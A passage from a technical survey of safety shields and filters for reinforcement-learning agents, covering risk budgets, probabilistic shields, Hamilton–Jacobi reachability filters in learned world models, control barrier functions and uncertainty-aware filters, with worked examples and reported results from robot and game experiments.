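The published theorem leaves out $V_0$ because its proof adds up risk only over the steps on which the task policy acts, omitting those on which the backup policy acts. Suppose a robot starts so close to a person that any first move has a 4% chance of contact, and afterwards the task policy uses its whole allowance at every step. With a 5% budget split equally over 1,000 steps, both of the theorem's conditions hold, but the violation probability is 8.7%. Making the step limits sum to $\epsilon-V_0$ fixes this. The limits can still sum to $\epsilon$ if the backup policy is perfectly safe at the start, as it is for a robot that can stay where it is.

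### Three ways to spend 5%

The delivery robot must stop within two steps of a warning, and each attempt to brake has a 10% chance of failing. Suppose the warning light flashes on 2% of steps. If the robot drives for one more step and then brakes until it stops, it has about a 0.022% chance of violating the constraint. Most of this risk is the 2% chance of a warning multiplied by the 1% chance that the brakes then fail twice.

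Goodall and Belardinelli discuss three ways to set the limits. Equal division sets every $\epsilon_t$ to $\epsilon/T$, where $T$ is the length of the episode. A convergent series, $\epsilon_t=6\epsilon/\big(\pi^2(t+1)^2\big)$, sums to $\epsilon$ even over an endless episode. A running budget starts at $\epsilon$ and shrinks as the agent takes risks. With a 5% budget over 1,000 steps, they give the following limits:

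| | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 100 | Step 1,000 | When the robot may drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | Never |
| Convergent series | 3.0% | 0.030% | 0.0003% | 0.000003% | The first 11 steps |
| Running budget | 5% | 5% if no risk charged yet | 5% if no risk charged yet | 5% if no risk charged yet | Until a braking attempt fails during a countdown |

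Equal division keeps the robot parked for the whole episode. The series allocates 94% of the permitted risk to the first ten steps, and from the 25th step its limits are lower than equal division's. The theorem restricts only the sum of the limits, so a designer who knows the 0.022% figure could set a limit just above it for the first 225 steps and zero afterwards. The robot could then drive for nearly a quarter of the episode and would use most of the permitted 5%.

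The running budget needs a rule for how much to subtract. Subtracting an action's full risk counts the same future danger again at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli instead subtract only the immediate risk $p_t$, the chance that a violation happens on this very step, and adjust for the agent having survived it:

$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-p_t}{1-p_t}$$

This is far less restrictive, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because limits that stay near 5% for hundreds of steps sum to far more than 5%. It can also exceed the permitted risk. When a warning comes, the robot's first braking attempt has no immediate risk, since a second attempt remains. If the first attempt succeeds, the budget is still 5%, although the robot has taken a 1% risk. Only a second attempt, with its immediate risk of 10%, uses up the budget and keeps the robot parked permanently. Over 20 warnings, the robot has a $1-0.9^{20}$,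 or 88%, chance of needing a second attempt. A tenth of these attempts fail, so the violation probability is 8.8%.

A fourth option is to tune the step limit as a setting, though Goodall and Belardinelli note that this gives up the guarantee. They did this in *Seaquest*, where the 1% step limits add up to 270 over a full 27,000-step episode, far above the maximum probability of 1.

Equal division would have been impractical there because it requires too many rollouts. With 512 rollouts, the smallest nonzero risk the shield can estimate is 0.2%. Ruling out a risk above 0.005% with 95% confidence takes about 60,000 rollouts without a violation, and dividing a 5% budget equally over 27,000 steps would require about 1.6 million rollouts before every action. Even in their small environments, checking each action with 10,000 rollouts slowed the agent to between 27 and 90 steps per second, compared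 with 2,000 or more when the dynamics were known.

### RECREG in small environments

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the two learning versions of RECREG, one that counts transitions and one that uses no model, on nine small tasks, including grid worlds and a simplified *Pacman*. The figures cover the last 100 episodes of ten training runs.

The detailed results are less favourable than Goodall and Belardinelli's summary that RECREG nearly always met its target. Both versions met the limit on all four tasks that allowed violations in 4% or 5% of episodes, but each met it on only one of the five tasks with a 1% limit. On the four tasks where each missed the limit, the version that counts transitions had violation rates between 1.4% and 3.3%, and the version without a model had rates between 2.0% and 10.6%. The 10.6% rate was on *Pacman*, where the counting version had a violation rate of 1.6%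 but a return of only 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the version without a model.

An ordinary learning agent with a fixed penalty for violations met the same four looser limits. It met none of the 1% limits, with violation rates between 1.5% and 12.3%. RECREG was therefore safer than this agent mainly under the strict limits, which RECREG usually exceeded too. The theorem assumes that the shield estimates each risk correctly, and small errors matter more when the permitted risk is small.

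### Why no shield can allow every safe policy

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can, in every environment, both enforce a risk limit strictly between 0 and 1 and avoid interfering with an agent that already respects it. When the limit is zero and the dynamics are known, the shield from Alshiekh and colleagues does both.

Suppose the limit is 50%. Each episode begins with a step that takes the agent to a left or right room with equal probability. Each room has a harmless button and a button that always causes harm.

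1. An agent that would press the harmful button only in the left room causes harm half the time. It respects the limit, so the shield must let it press that button.
2. The same argument applies to an agent that would press the harmful button only in the right room.
3. An agent that would press the harmful button in both rooms looks exactly like one of these two agents in any single episode. The shield must therefore let it act, and it causes harm every time.

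The violation probability depends on what the agent would do in both rooms, but the shield observes only one of them. Adding a random step beforehand extends the proof to other limits. With a 1% limit, for example, the agent could enter one of the two rooms in 2% of episodes and end the other episodes safely. RECREG is consistent with this result because it interferes with safe policies. In the two rooms, it would block both harmful buttons.

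The most common probabilistic shields, called $\delta$-shields, don't enforce the limit either. A $\delta$-shield compares the risk of the proposed action with that of the safest one, and blocks the action if the difference or the ratio is too large. Suppose a robot crosses three junctions, and at each of the first two it can take a harmless detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of harm. At the third, a 10% chance of harm is unavoidable. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both, so a 20% limit allows one. At each of the first two junctions, the lowest achievable risk is 19% after the shortcut and 10% after the detour, so a $\delta$-shield permits both shortcuts or neither. A shield has to use the agent's history to permit exactly one.

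### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues propose three kinds of shield that use the history. The shields differ in how they treat the parts of the agent's behaviour that the current episode doesn't show.

The optimistic shield fills in the unseen parts with the safest possible behaviour. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable violation probability from state $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the lowest achievable one after the agent's choice $d$ there. The difference is the extra risk that the choice adds. The shield weights each difference by the probability of the history $h_k$ that led to the choice, and permits the agent's choices as long as the sum fits within the limit $\nu$:

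$$\sum_k\Pr(h_k)\big[Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big]\le\nu-V_{\min}(s_0)$$

This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within the limit. In the two-room example, it permits both harmful buttons. The pessimistic shield guarantees the limit by filling in the unseen parts with the most dangerous behaviour, and it permits neither button in the example.

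The two shields also differ at the robot's junctions. Suppose the risk limit is 20% and the robot tosses a coin at the first junction to decide whether to take the shortcut. If it then behaves as safely as possible, its total risk is 14.5%, so the optimistic shield permits the coin toss. If it also takes the next shortcut, its total risk is 23.05%, so the pessimistic shield makes it take the detour.

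A saturated shield keeps the risk within the limit, and permitting any further policy would break that limit. In the two rooms, it could permit the harmful button on the left only, or on the right only. It could also permit harm with a probability of up to 30% on the left and 70% on the right. The designer has to choose a split, or let the agent's behaviour determine one.

Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist, but they have no general algorithm for finding one. To approach one gradually, they start with a shield that permits only the safest actions and go through a log of an agent's intended choices. For each choice, they calculate the violation probability of the most dangerous policy that the shield would permit if the choice were added, and they add it only if this probability stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, because the first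 harmful button to appear uses up the permitted risk.

An online version starts without a log and updates the shield after each episode. Updating it during an episode would break the guarantee, because whether the episode led to the left or the right room, the update would add the harmful button in that room and permit it at once.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four simulated tasks with up to 87,000 states. The table gives results for agents that pursued reward and ignored safety. Each entry under a shield gives the violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted:

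| Task | Limit | No shield | Safest actions only | $\delta$-shield (difference) | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 10% | 12.5% | 0%; 2% | 0%; 2% | 10%; 20% |
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0%; 77% | 47.9%; 100% | 5%; 85% |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 21% | 24.0%; 100% | 20%; 66% |
| Larger drone delivery | 5% | 91.2% | 0%; 16% | 0%; 16% | 5%; 26% |

In these four cases the $\delta$-shield either changed nothing or permitted only the safest actions. On the power management task, it left the violation probability at 47.9% whether the limit was 1%, 5% or 20%. The shields built from logs used the whole permitted risk and allowed more of the agent's choices than the shield that permitted only the safest actions. The online version did nearly as well in most cases and handled at least 700 checks per second.

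These shields learn only from choices already observed. On the smaller drone task, the log-built shield gave an agent that acted at random no more freedom than the shield that permits only the safest actions, probably because the agent seldom repeated a history. A cautious power management agent had a violation probability of 6.3% without a shield, well within a 20% limit, yet the log-built shield blocked about 2% of its choices.

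### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

The impossibility proof applies to shields that see only the agent's history and its present choice. ProbShield, the method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), avoids it by making the agent commit to a division of the risk in advance. The method adds a number $r$ to the state, the violation probability still permitted from here. At each step, the agent chooses a probability $\delta(a)$ for each action and a share $r'$ of the risk for each state that could follow. The shares must satisfy

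$$\sum_a\delta(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,r'(a,s')\le r\qquad\text{and}\qquad r'(a,s')\ge V_{\min}(s')$$

So the expected share can't exceed the risk currently permitted, and no state can get less than its unavoidable risk. A state where the requirement is already broken needs a share of 1. Since the expected share never rises, the probability of reaching such a state is at most the initial $r$. In the two-room example, to press the harmful button in the left room, the agent has to assign that room a share of 1 before the episode splits, which leaves none for the right room.

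The same rule corrects the running budget. Suppose a warning comes when the delivery robot has 5% left. If its first braking attempt fails, the second will have a 10% risk, so that outcome must be allotted 10%. This leaves $(5\%-0.1\times10\%)/0.9$, or 4.4%, for a successful stop. The budget falls even after a success because the robot took a risk. Further successful stops bring it to 3.8%, 3.1%, 2.4%, 1.5% and 0.6%. The last figure is less than the 1% risk of one more warning, so the robot soon has to park for the rest of the episode.

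The price is a more complicated decision. With four actions and four possible next states for each, the agent has to choose four probabilities and up to 16 shares at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli compared ProbShield with the exact version of RECREG on four tasks, giving both the true transition probabilities. Each entry gives the average return and the share of episodes with a violation:

| Task | Limit | Exact RECREG | ProbShield |
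|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 4% | −21.4; 4.9% | −26.0; 1.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 5% | 1.00; 0% | 0.93; 2.2% |
| Grid world with bombs | 1% | 26.3; 0.3% | 19.0; 1.5% |
| Simplified *Pacman* | 1% | 0.995; 0.3% | 0.966; 0.7% |

RECREG had a higher return than ProbShield on every task. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the difference to ProbShield's larger set of possible decisions, which is harder to optimise. In the media streaming task, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty and loses a point whenever it uses the fast setting. ProbShield used only a quarter of the permitted risk on this task.

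Each method also slightly exceeded one limit, RECREG in media streaming and ProbShield in the grid world. If each figure covers 1,000 episodes, as in the main experiments, a policy whose true violation probability equals the limit would show a violation rate at least this high about 8% or 9% of the time. Chance could explain both misses, but if RECREG's run used the running budget, overspending could also explain its miss.

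### Nested requirements

SC2 extends this idea to requirements that contain one probability statement inside another. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues test it on the nested formula given earlier, with the inner threshold at 60% and the outer threshold $q$ at 50% or 90%. The state includes two promised probabilities. The inner one is the chance of avoiding unsafe states from here on, and the outer one is the chance of never entering a state where the inner one is below 60%. The agent chooses new values of both for every possible next state. For each probability, the average of the new values must be at least the current value, and the outer probability must be zero wherever the inner one is below 60%.

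A single best value for each state is no longer enough. In Ohlmann and colleagues' two-route example, one route is better for the inner probability and the other for the outer. SC2 therefore first calculates which combinations of promises some policy can keep for each state.

It then trains a neural network with proximal policy optimisation. If the network outputs probabilities and promises that break the rules, SC2 mixes in just enough of a known valid output to satisfy the rules. Every policy used in training therefore meets the requirement. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that some policy of this form achieves the highest reward possible for a safe policy.

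The experiments ran SC2 on a media-streaming task, a grid world and two versions of *Pacman*. The larger *Pacman* had more than 100,000 states, even though the safety calculation left out the coins, which don't affect safety. The experiments compare rewards under the two values of $q$ and rely on the proofs for safety. They show that SC2 can run on problems of this size, but both requirements are loose. With $q=0.5$, the inner condition at the start still allows harm in up to 40% of episodes. With $q=0.9$, the maximum is 10%, because an unsafe state always violates the inner condition.

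### When a learned model supplies the probabilities

Exact RECREG, ProbShield, SC2 and the shields from Heck and colleagues all need the true transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety. If the probabilities come from a learned model instead, the violation probability stays within the budget under that model but can exceed it in the real environment.

The delivery robot's dry-floor model puts the failure rate of its brakes at 5%, but the true rate is 10%. Under ProbShield's rule, the outcome in which the first attempt fails then needs a share of only 5%. If the remaining budget is 5%, a successful stop gets $(5\%-0.05\times5\%)/0.95$, which is exactly 5%, so the budget never falls while the first attempt keeps succeeding. If the robot parks for good after one failed attempt, its probability of a violation over 20 warnings is 3.2% in the model and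 8.8% in reality.

The learning versions of RECREG don't need the true probabilities in advance, but their guarantee is weaker. For the version that counts transitions, Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the episode limit holds with a probability of at least $1-\sum_t\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is the chance that the check at step $t$ is wrong. These chances add up over the episode, so with $\delta_t=1\%$ the bound falls to zero after 100 steps. The number of rollouts grows only with the logarithm of $1/\delta$, so reducing the chance of a sampling error from 1% to 0.001% takes about 2.3 times as many. Tightening the step limits requires far more rollouts, because the tolerance has to shrink with the limits.

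ProbShield and SC2 have another problem with latent states, because they assign a share of the risk to every possible next state. In Goodall and Belardinelli's version of DreamerV3, the code for each observation consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about $10^{48}$ possible codes. An agent can't list a share for each code, so it would need a learned function to assign the shares.

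*ProSh* (2025) tracks a risk budget without a model. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned critic that estimates the backup policy's risk. Its theory focuses on deterministic environments, where each action leads to only one next state, so the agent doesn't need to divide the risk among several. For environments with randomness, the paper suggests learning a function to guide the division, but leaves this to future work.

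## Recognising states from which harm can no longer be avoided

A risk budget helps only while the agent still has a safe action to choose. A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ metres to stop. Suppose a wall is 20 metres ahead and there is no room to steer around it. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but even if a shield applies full braking now, the car will hit the wall in 1.4 seconds at about 9 m/s.

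Nakamura and colleagues distinguish failures, where the harm has already happened, from the larger set of doomed states, in which the agent will fail whatever it does. Their latent safety filter is designed to recognise doomed states from camera images and to act before the agent enters one.

### The worst moment on the best path

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, computes the doomed states from a description of the failures. The designer supplies a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in a failure and positive elsewhere. For the car, it can be the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond it. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

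$$V(s_0)=\max_{a_0,a_1,\dots}\;\min_{t\ge0}\;\ell(s_t)$$

If the dynamics are a known function $s'=f(s,a)$, the value satisfies a Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the wall and makes a decision every half second. Under full braking it covers 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 metres in successive half seconds and stops 5 metres short. If it coasts for the first half second, it is 20 metres away at full speed, and its best path from there ends 5 metres beyond the wall. So

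$$V=\min\{30,\;\max\{5,-5\}\}=5$$

The maximum selects braking, the better of the two actions. The minimum replaces the current margin of 30 metres with the smaller future one. Since the value is positive, the car can still avoid harm, but it has to brake now.

Adding up the margins instead of taking their minimum can rank a trip with a collision above a safe one. Margins of 5, 5, −1 and 5 metres, where −1 is a collision, have a higher total than four margins of 1 metre. A penalty of 1 per step of contact would rank these two trips correctly, but it is zero on every harmless trip, so it doesn't distinguish a clearance of one centimetre from one of five metres. The minimum margin measures how bad the worst moment was, regardless of what came before or after.

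The classical method also allows for disturbances. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) describes a game against the worst disturbance the designer has allowed for. This version is as restrictive as the worst-case shields described earlier.

### Why the equation needs a discount

The Bellman equation has more than one solution. If every margin is above −100, a function that assigns −100 to every state also satisfies it, because the minimum is always −100. As with undiscounted costs, a learning algorithm may therefore never correct a bad starting estimate.

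Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced a discounted version that has only one solution:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Each update now mixes in a little of the current margin, and each round of updates multiplies the error in the estimates by at most $\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original safety value.

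As with discounted costs, a distant failure can then look harmless. Suppose the margin is 1 until a failure and −1 from then on. In a doomed state $k$ steps before the failure, the discounted value is $1-2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.99$, this value is positive when the failure is at least 69 steps away, so a filter that checks only the sign would classify the state as safe. Nakamura and colleagues use $\gamma=0.9999$, which raises that distance to about 6,900 steps, or nearly eight minutes for their robot arm at 15 decisions a second.

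El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, avoid the wrong sign by multiplying each future margin by a discount before taking the minimum. A negative margin stays negative however far away it is, but it can become very small. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a margin of −1 that is 500 steps ahead counts as −0.007, and a neural network's error could easily hide that.

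Learning is also slow because each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for humanoid robots, instead uses the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps in each update. This number averages 100 in the main setting, before the end of a recording cuts some sequences short. The method located the boundary of the safe states more accurately than one-step updates did. However, it evaluates one given policy, so a negative value means that this policy will fail, but another policy might still avoid failure.

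### Reachability inside a world model

The classical way to solve the equation is to put a grid over the states. With 100 points per dimension, a car described by its position and heading needs a million cells. One of the latent states in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments has 544 dimensions, so no grid is possible. They learn the value by reinforcement learning in imagination, using this equation:

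$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_a\;\mathbb E_{\hat z'\sim p(\cdot\mid z,a)}\big[V(\hat z')\big]\Big\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $\ell$ is the failure classifier trained on labelled images, and $p$ is the world model's prediction of the next latent state. Training keeps the imagined rollouts short, 25 steps in the car task, so that they stay close to the world model's training data. Training produces the value and a safety policy that picks the action with the highest value, without new failures in the real environment.

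While the robot operates, the filter predicts the state one step after the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The expected value over predicted futures can stay above the safety threshold even when some of those futures are disastrous. The experiments squash the classifier's output to lie between −1 and 1, and the simulated arm used a threshold of 0.4. If 29% of the predicted futures from a state score −1, the worst possible, and the other 71% score 1, the state's value is about $0.71-0.29=0.42$, so the filter would let the task policy continue. Nakamura and colleagues suggest two replacements for the average but test neither. One is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst share of outcomes. The other is the worst of $N$ sampled predictions, which can miss rare disasters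 if $N$ is small. If a disaster has a 5% probability, ten samples miss it 60% of the time, while 100 samples miss it 0.6% of the time.

The world model in the robot-arm experiment predicts only one next state. It is trained to minimise squared error, and the best single prediction under that loss is the average of the possible outcomes. A rare spill can therefore disappear from the prediction before the filter evaluates it.

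### A car with an exact solution to compare against

The first experiment uses a simulated car simple enough to compute the exact answer on a grid. The car drives at a constant 1 metre per second, can go straight or turn at 1.25 radians per second, and must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 metres. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If it heads straight for the obstacle's centre, it can no longer avoid a collision once it is within $\sqrt{1.3^2-0.8^2}\approx1.02$ metres of the centre, which is about half a metre from the obstacle's edge.

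Nakamura and colleagues compared the latent filter, which received images and the car's heading, with a filter that learned by the same method from the true state, dynamics and margin. The latent filter had an F1 score of 0.984 for separating safe states from those where harm could no longer be avoided, and the other filter scored 0.987.

The latent filter, which worked from images, classified 1.4% of the doomed states as safe and 2.7% of the safe states as doomed. For the filter that used the true state, these rates were 5% and 1%. The latent filter was therefore more cautious, which the F1 scores don't show.

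Recognising a state from which harm can no longer be avoided is also different from staying out of one. The latent safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 (96%) of the 250 starting states in which the exact controller could avoid it, and the policy with the true state did so from 246 (98.4%).

Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on drives without right turns. The filter built on it classified failure as unavoidable in states where the car could escape only by turning right. Missing data about an escape therefore makes the filter overcautious. The training data also have to include failures, because a model trained without them can't predict them.

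### Clutter and an open bag

In the second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The task policy was a DreamerV3 agent trained with a penalty for toppling. The comparison filter, SQRL, used the same world model and failure classifier, but its critic added up discounted costs to estimate the risk of a violation. Each version ran from 50 starting positions:

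| | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With 50 runs each, the gap between 20% and 28% could easily be chance. SQRL's sensitivity to its limit is much clearer, since halving the limit stopped most of the useful work but prevented few accidents. Even with the best filter, one run in five had an accident. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a fallen block until step 28.

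The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of sweets. The data were 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. Labelling took about two and a half hours, because a person only had to mark the first frame of each spill. To get a reliably unsafe task policy, Nakamura and colleagues trained one on demonstrations of lifting the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing could fall out.

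With the bag open, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a fall of 63.6%. Three of the four spills with the filter were a single sweet, whereas the unfiltered policy often lost about 85% of the bag. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with only 15 runs, the true spill rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 55%. A second task policy, trained on good grasps, spilled one sweet in one of 15 runs both with and without the filter.

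The same filter also screened a human operator's commands. It blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end, slowed a sideways drag and allowed a lift by the open end. It worked on bags of other colours from the same brand, but not on stiffer bags from another brand. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised these as bags but the world model had never learned how they move. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) has since used such filters to steer a walking humanoid around a bin, using a camera, a laser scanner or both.

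### Correcting an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches policies does nothing until the last moment and then abandons the task. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. If $B(s)$ is positive in states from which the agent can stay safe, the filter picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

$$B\big(f(s,a)\big)\ge\alpha B(s),\qquad 0\le\alpha<1$$

One step may therefore use up at most a share $1-\alpha$ of the remaining margin. The safety value can serve as $B$.

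Suppose the car is 65 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, so its value is 40 metres. Coasting for half a second would reduce the value to 30. With $\alpha=0.85$ the value must stay at 34 or more, which requires braking at about 3 m/s². A switching filter would let the car coast until it was less than 35 metres from the wall and then brake at the full 8 m/s². The gentler filter makes smaller corrections but starts earlier, about 92 metres from the wall.

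Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found two reasons why the values from existing latent filters don't work this way. First, the failure classifier's output, called the margin, jumps from strongly positive to strongly negative at the edge of a failure, so until then nearly all actions look equally safe. They prove that the value's steepness is at most proportional to the margin's, but only if the dynamics hardly spread nearby states apart, which nobody can guarantee in a latent space. Second, the critic learns almost entirely from the safety policy's actions, but the filter uses it to evaluate the task policy's actions.

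The LatentCBF method adds a penalty that requires no extra labels on the classifier's slope between safe and failed examples. It also uses the task policy to generate half of the imagined training episodes.

In a simulated car task, the penalty cut the margin's largest jump between steps by 86%. With the smoother margin, the corrected actions differed from the proposed ones by 1.1 on average, 45% less than the 2.0 for a switching filter with the same margin. Both filters avoided every collision in 100 runs. The 45% somewhat overstates the gain, because a switching filter with the original margin averaged 1.5, though it was safe in only 97% of runs. The averages also cover only the steps where a filter changed the action, so they don't show which filter interfered more in total.

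The results with the bag of sweets are more convincing. The task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps, and each filter ran 20 times from each of three starting positions:

| | Spilled | Stalled without lifting | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

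The switching filter replaced every spill with a stall, so the robot finished the task no more often than without it. LatentCBF steered the robot towards safe grasps, but the robot still stalled in 60% of the runs from one position, where the corrections sometimes pushed it into situations unfamiliar to the task policy. No spills in 60 runs is consistent with a spill rate of up to about 5%.

LatentCBF corrects a proposed action by sampling thousands of alternatives, discarding those that break the barrier condition and keeping the one closest to the proposal. A critic that scores actions directly can check 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds. Running the world model for each candidate instead took 41 milliseconds for ten candidates and ran out of graphics card memory at fifty.

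### Deadlines and ordered conditions

The latent filter directly handles one kind of requirement, which is never to enter a set of states that the classifier can recognise. Each new set requires a new value function, unless the filter takes the constraint as an input. AnySafe takes the constraint as an image, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) aims to do the same with constraints stated in words.

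A deadline needs memory, so the value has to depend on a product state, here the latent state paired with the automaton's memory state $q$:

$$V(z,q)=\min\Big\{\ell(q),\;\max_a\mathbb E\big[V(z',\Delta(q,L(z')))\big]\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(q)$ is −1 if $q$ is Violated and 1 otherwise, and $L(z')$ stands for the labels the model predicts. Ordered conditions work the same way. For "stay out of blue until you reach green", $q$ records whether the agent has been to green.

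With this margin and no discount, the value is $1-2p$, where $p$ is the lowest achievable violation probability. The average value therefore determines $p$ exactly, and a 1% limit corresponds to a threshold of 0.98, as it did for Automaton Constrained Q-Learning. However, the designer loses the measure of distance to danger that LatentCBF needs for its gradual corrections.

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) extends safety values to a broad class of temporal formulas, using a timer that counts down at each step. The paper shows why "eventually" is difficult to handle without a timer. If an agent can reach its goal in one step from anywhere, waiting never makes the goal unreachable, so waiting has the same value as going there, and an agent that maximises the value may wait forever. In the paper's drone demonstration, a filter for collisions alone kept the drone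 safe but let it break its other instructions, while a filter for the whole formula enforced both. The proofs assume deterministic dynamics.

### When to prefer a reachability filter to rollouts

Fixed-length rollouts can miss dangers beyond their last step. A safety value has no fixed horizon, though discounting limits how far ahead it can account for danger.

A reachability filter is therefore the better choice when failure follows long after the mistake that caused it, when actions have fairly predictable effects, or when nobody has a reliable backup policy. It is also much faster at run time. Nakamura and colleagues' switching filter needs one world-model prediction per action, whereas AMBS needs 7,680. Because a reachability filter doesn't depend on the task policy, the same filter can guard several policies or a human operator.

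Rollouts are better when the requirement sets a numerical limit on the violation probability, because they estimate that probability directly, while a safety value built from distances doesn't. If the model predicts the labels, rollouts also make it easier to change a requirement, because there is no value function to retrain. A designer can combine the two methods by using the reachability filter's safety policy as the backup policy in RECREG and counting how often rollouts that switch to it end in a violation.

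## Finding out where the model is wrong about danger

Rollout checks and reachability filters both rely on the world model, and the model tends to be least accurate about danger. Recordings of a competent driver contain few crashes, so a model trained on them has few examples of how crashes begin, and its mistakes about crashes add little to its average loss.

### How training and planning exploit the model's errors

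Optimisation makes these mistakes matter more because, as Wang and colleagues note, it can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a model wrongly predicts that each dangerous plan is safe with a 2% chance, independently of the others. A planner that compares 100 fast, dangerous plans has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or 87%, chance of finding at least one that passes the model's safety check, and it will choose that plan if it is the fastest one that passes.

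Delgrange gives the example of a delivery agent that has trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. It finds a shortcut it has rarely visited, and the model predicts a safe, fast trip because the data contain no forklifts there. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) construct a small environment with the same problem. One action leads to a region where every reward is negative, but the agent takes it so rarely that errors about the region barely affect the training loss. The learned model assigns part of that region a reward of 20, so the best policy in the model takes the action every time.

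### Treating uncertainty as a failure

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of a world model that wrongly predicts safety. A simulated car has to avoid a circular region and a rectangular one, but the training data contain no drives into the rectangle. When an imagined rollout takes the car into the rectangle, the car jumps to a safe position outside it in the next frame. A latent safety filter trained on these rollouts wrongly learns that entering the rectangle is harmless.

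Their method, UNISafe, treats high model uncertainty as a failure in its own right. It trains an ensemble, a group of networks that start from different random weights and learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. Where the data are plentiful, the networks tend to agree. With $f_1,\dots,f_K$ as their predicted distributions and $H$ as a measure of spread, the uncertainty is

$$u=H\left(\frac1K\sum_{k}f_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_k H(f_k)$$

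The formula separates the model's ignorance from randomness in the environment. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and $u$ is zero. But if each network confidently predicts a different outcome, the first term is much larger than the second, so $u$ is large.

The filter then replaces the failure margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\min\{\ell(z),\;\kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

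where $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. This is negative in a known failure and also whenever $u$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The safety policy therefore learns to avoid both.

In one test, the model was trained on 1,000 safe drives and no failures. The filter correctly identified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones, but raising its threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states identified to 43%. A filter that measured only how familiar the predicted latent state was also performed poorly, with a balanced accuracy of 77%. The model predicts that the car jumps to a familiar place, so the sign of danger is in the transition rather than the resulting state.

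In a harder test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each version ran from 1,000 starting positions:

| | Succeeded safely | Failed | Did neither | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting randomness as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

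UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that the ordinary filter let through, but it intervened far more often. Counting randomness as uncertainty made the arm time out in more than a quarter of the runs, with no clear gain in safety. A failure rate of 20% is still high, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even where data are plentiful.

### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

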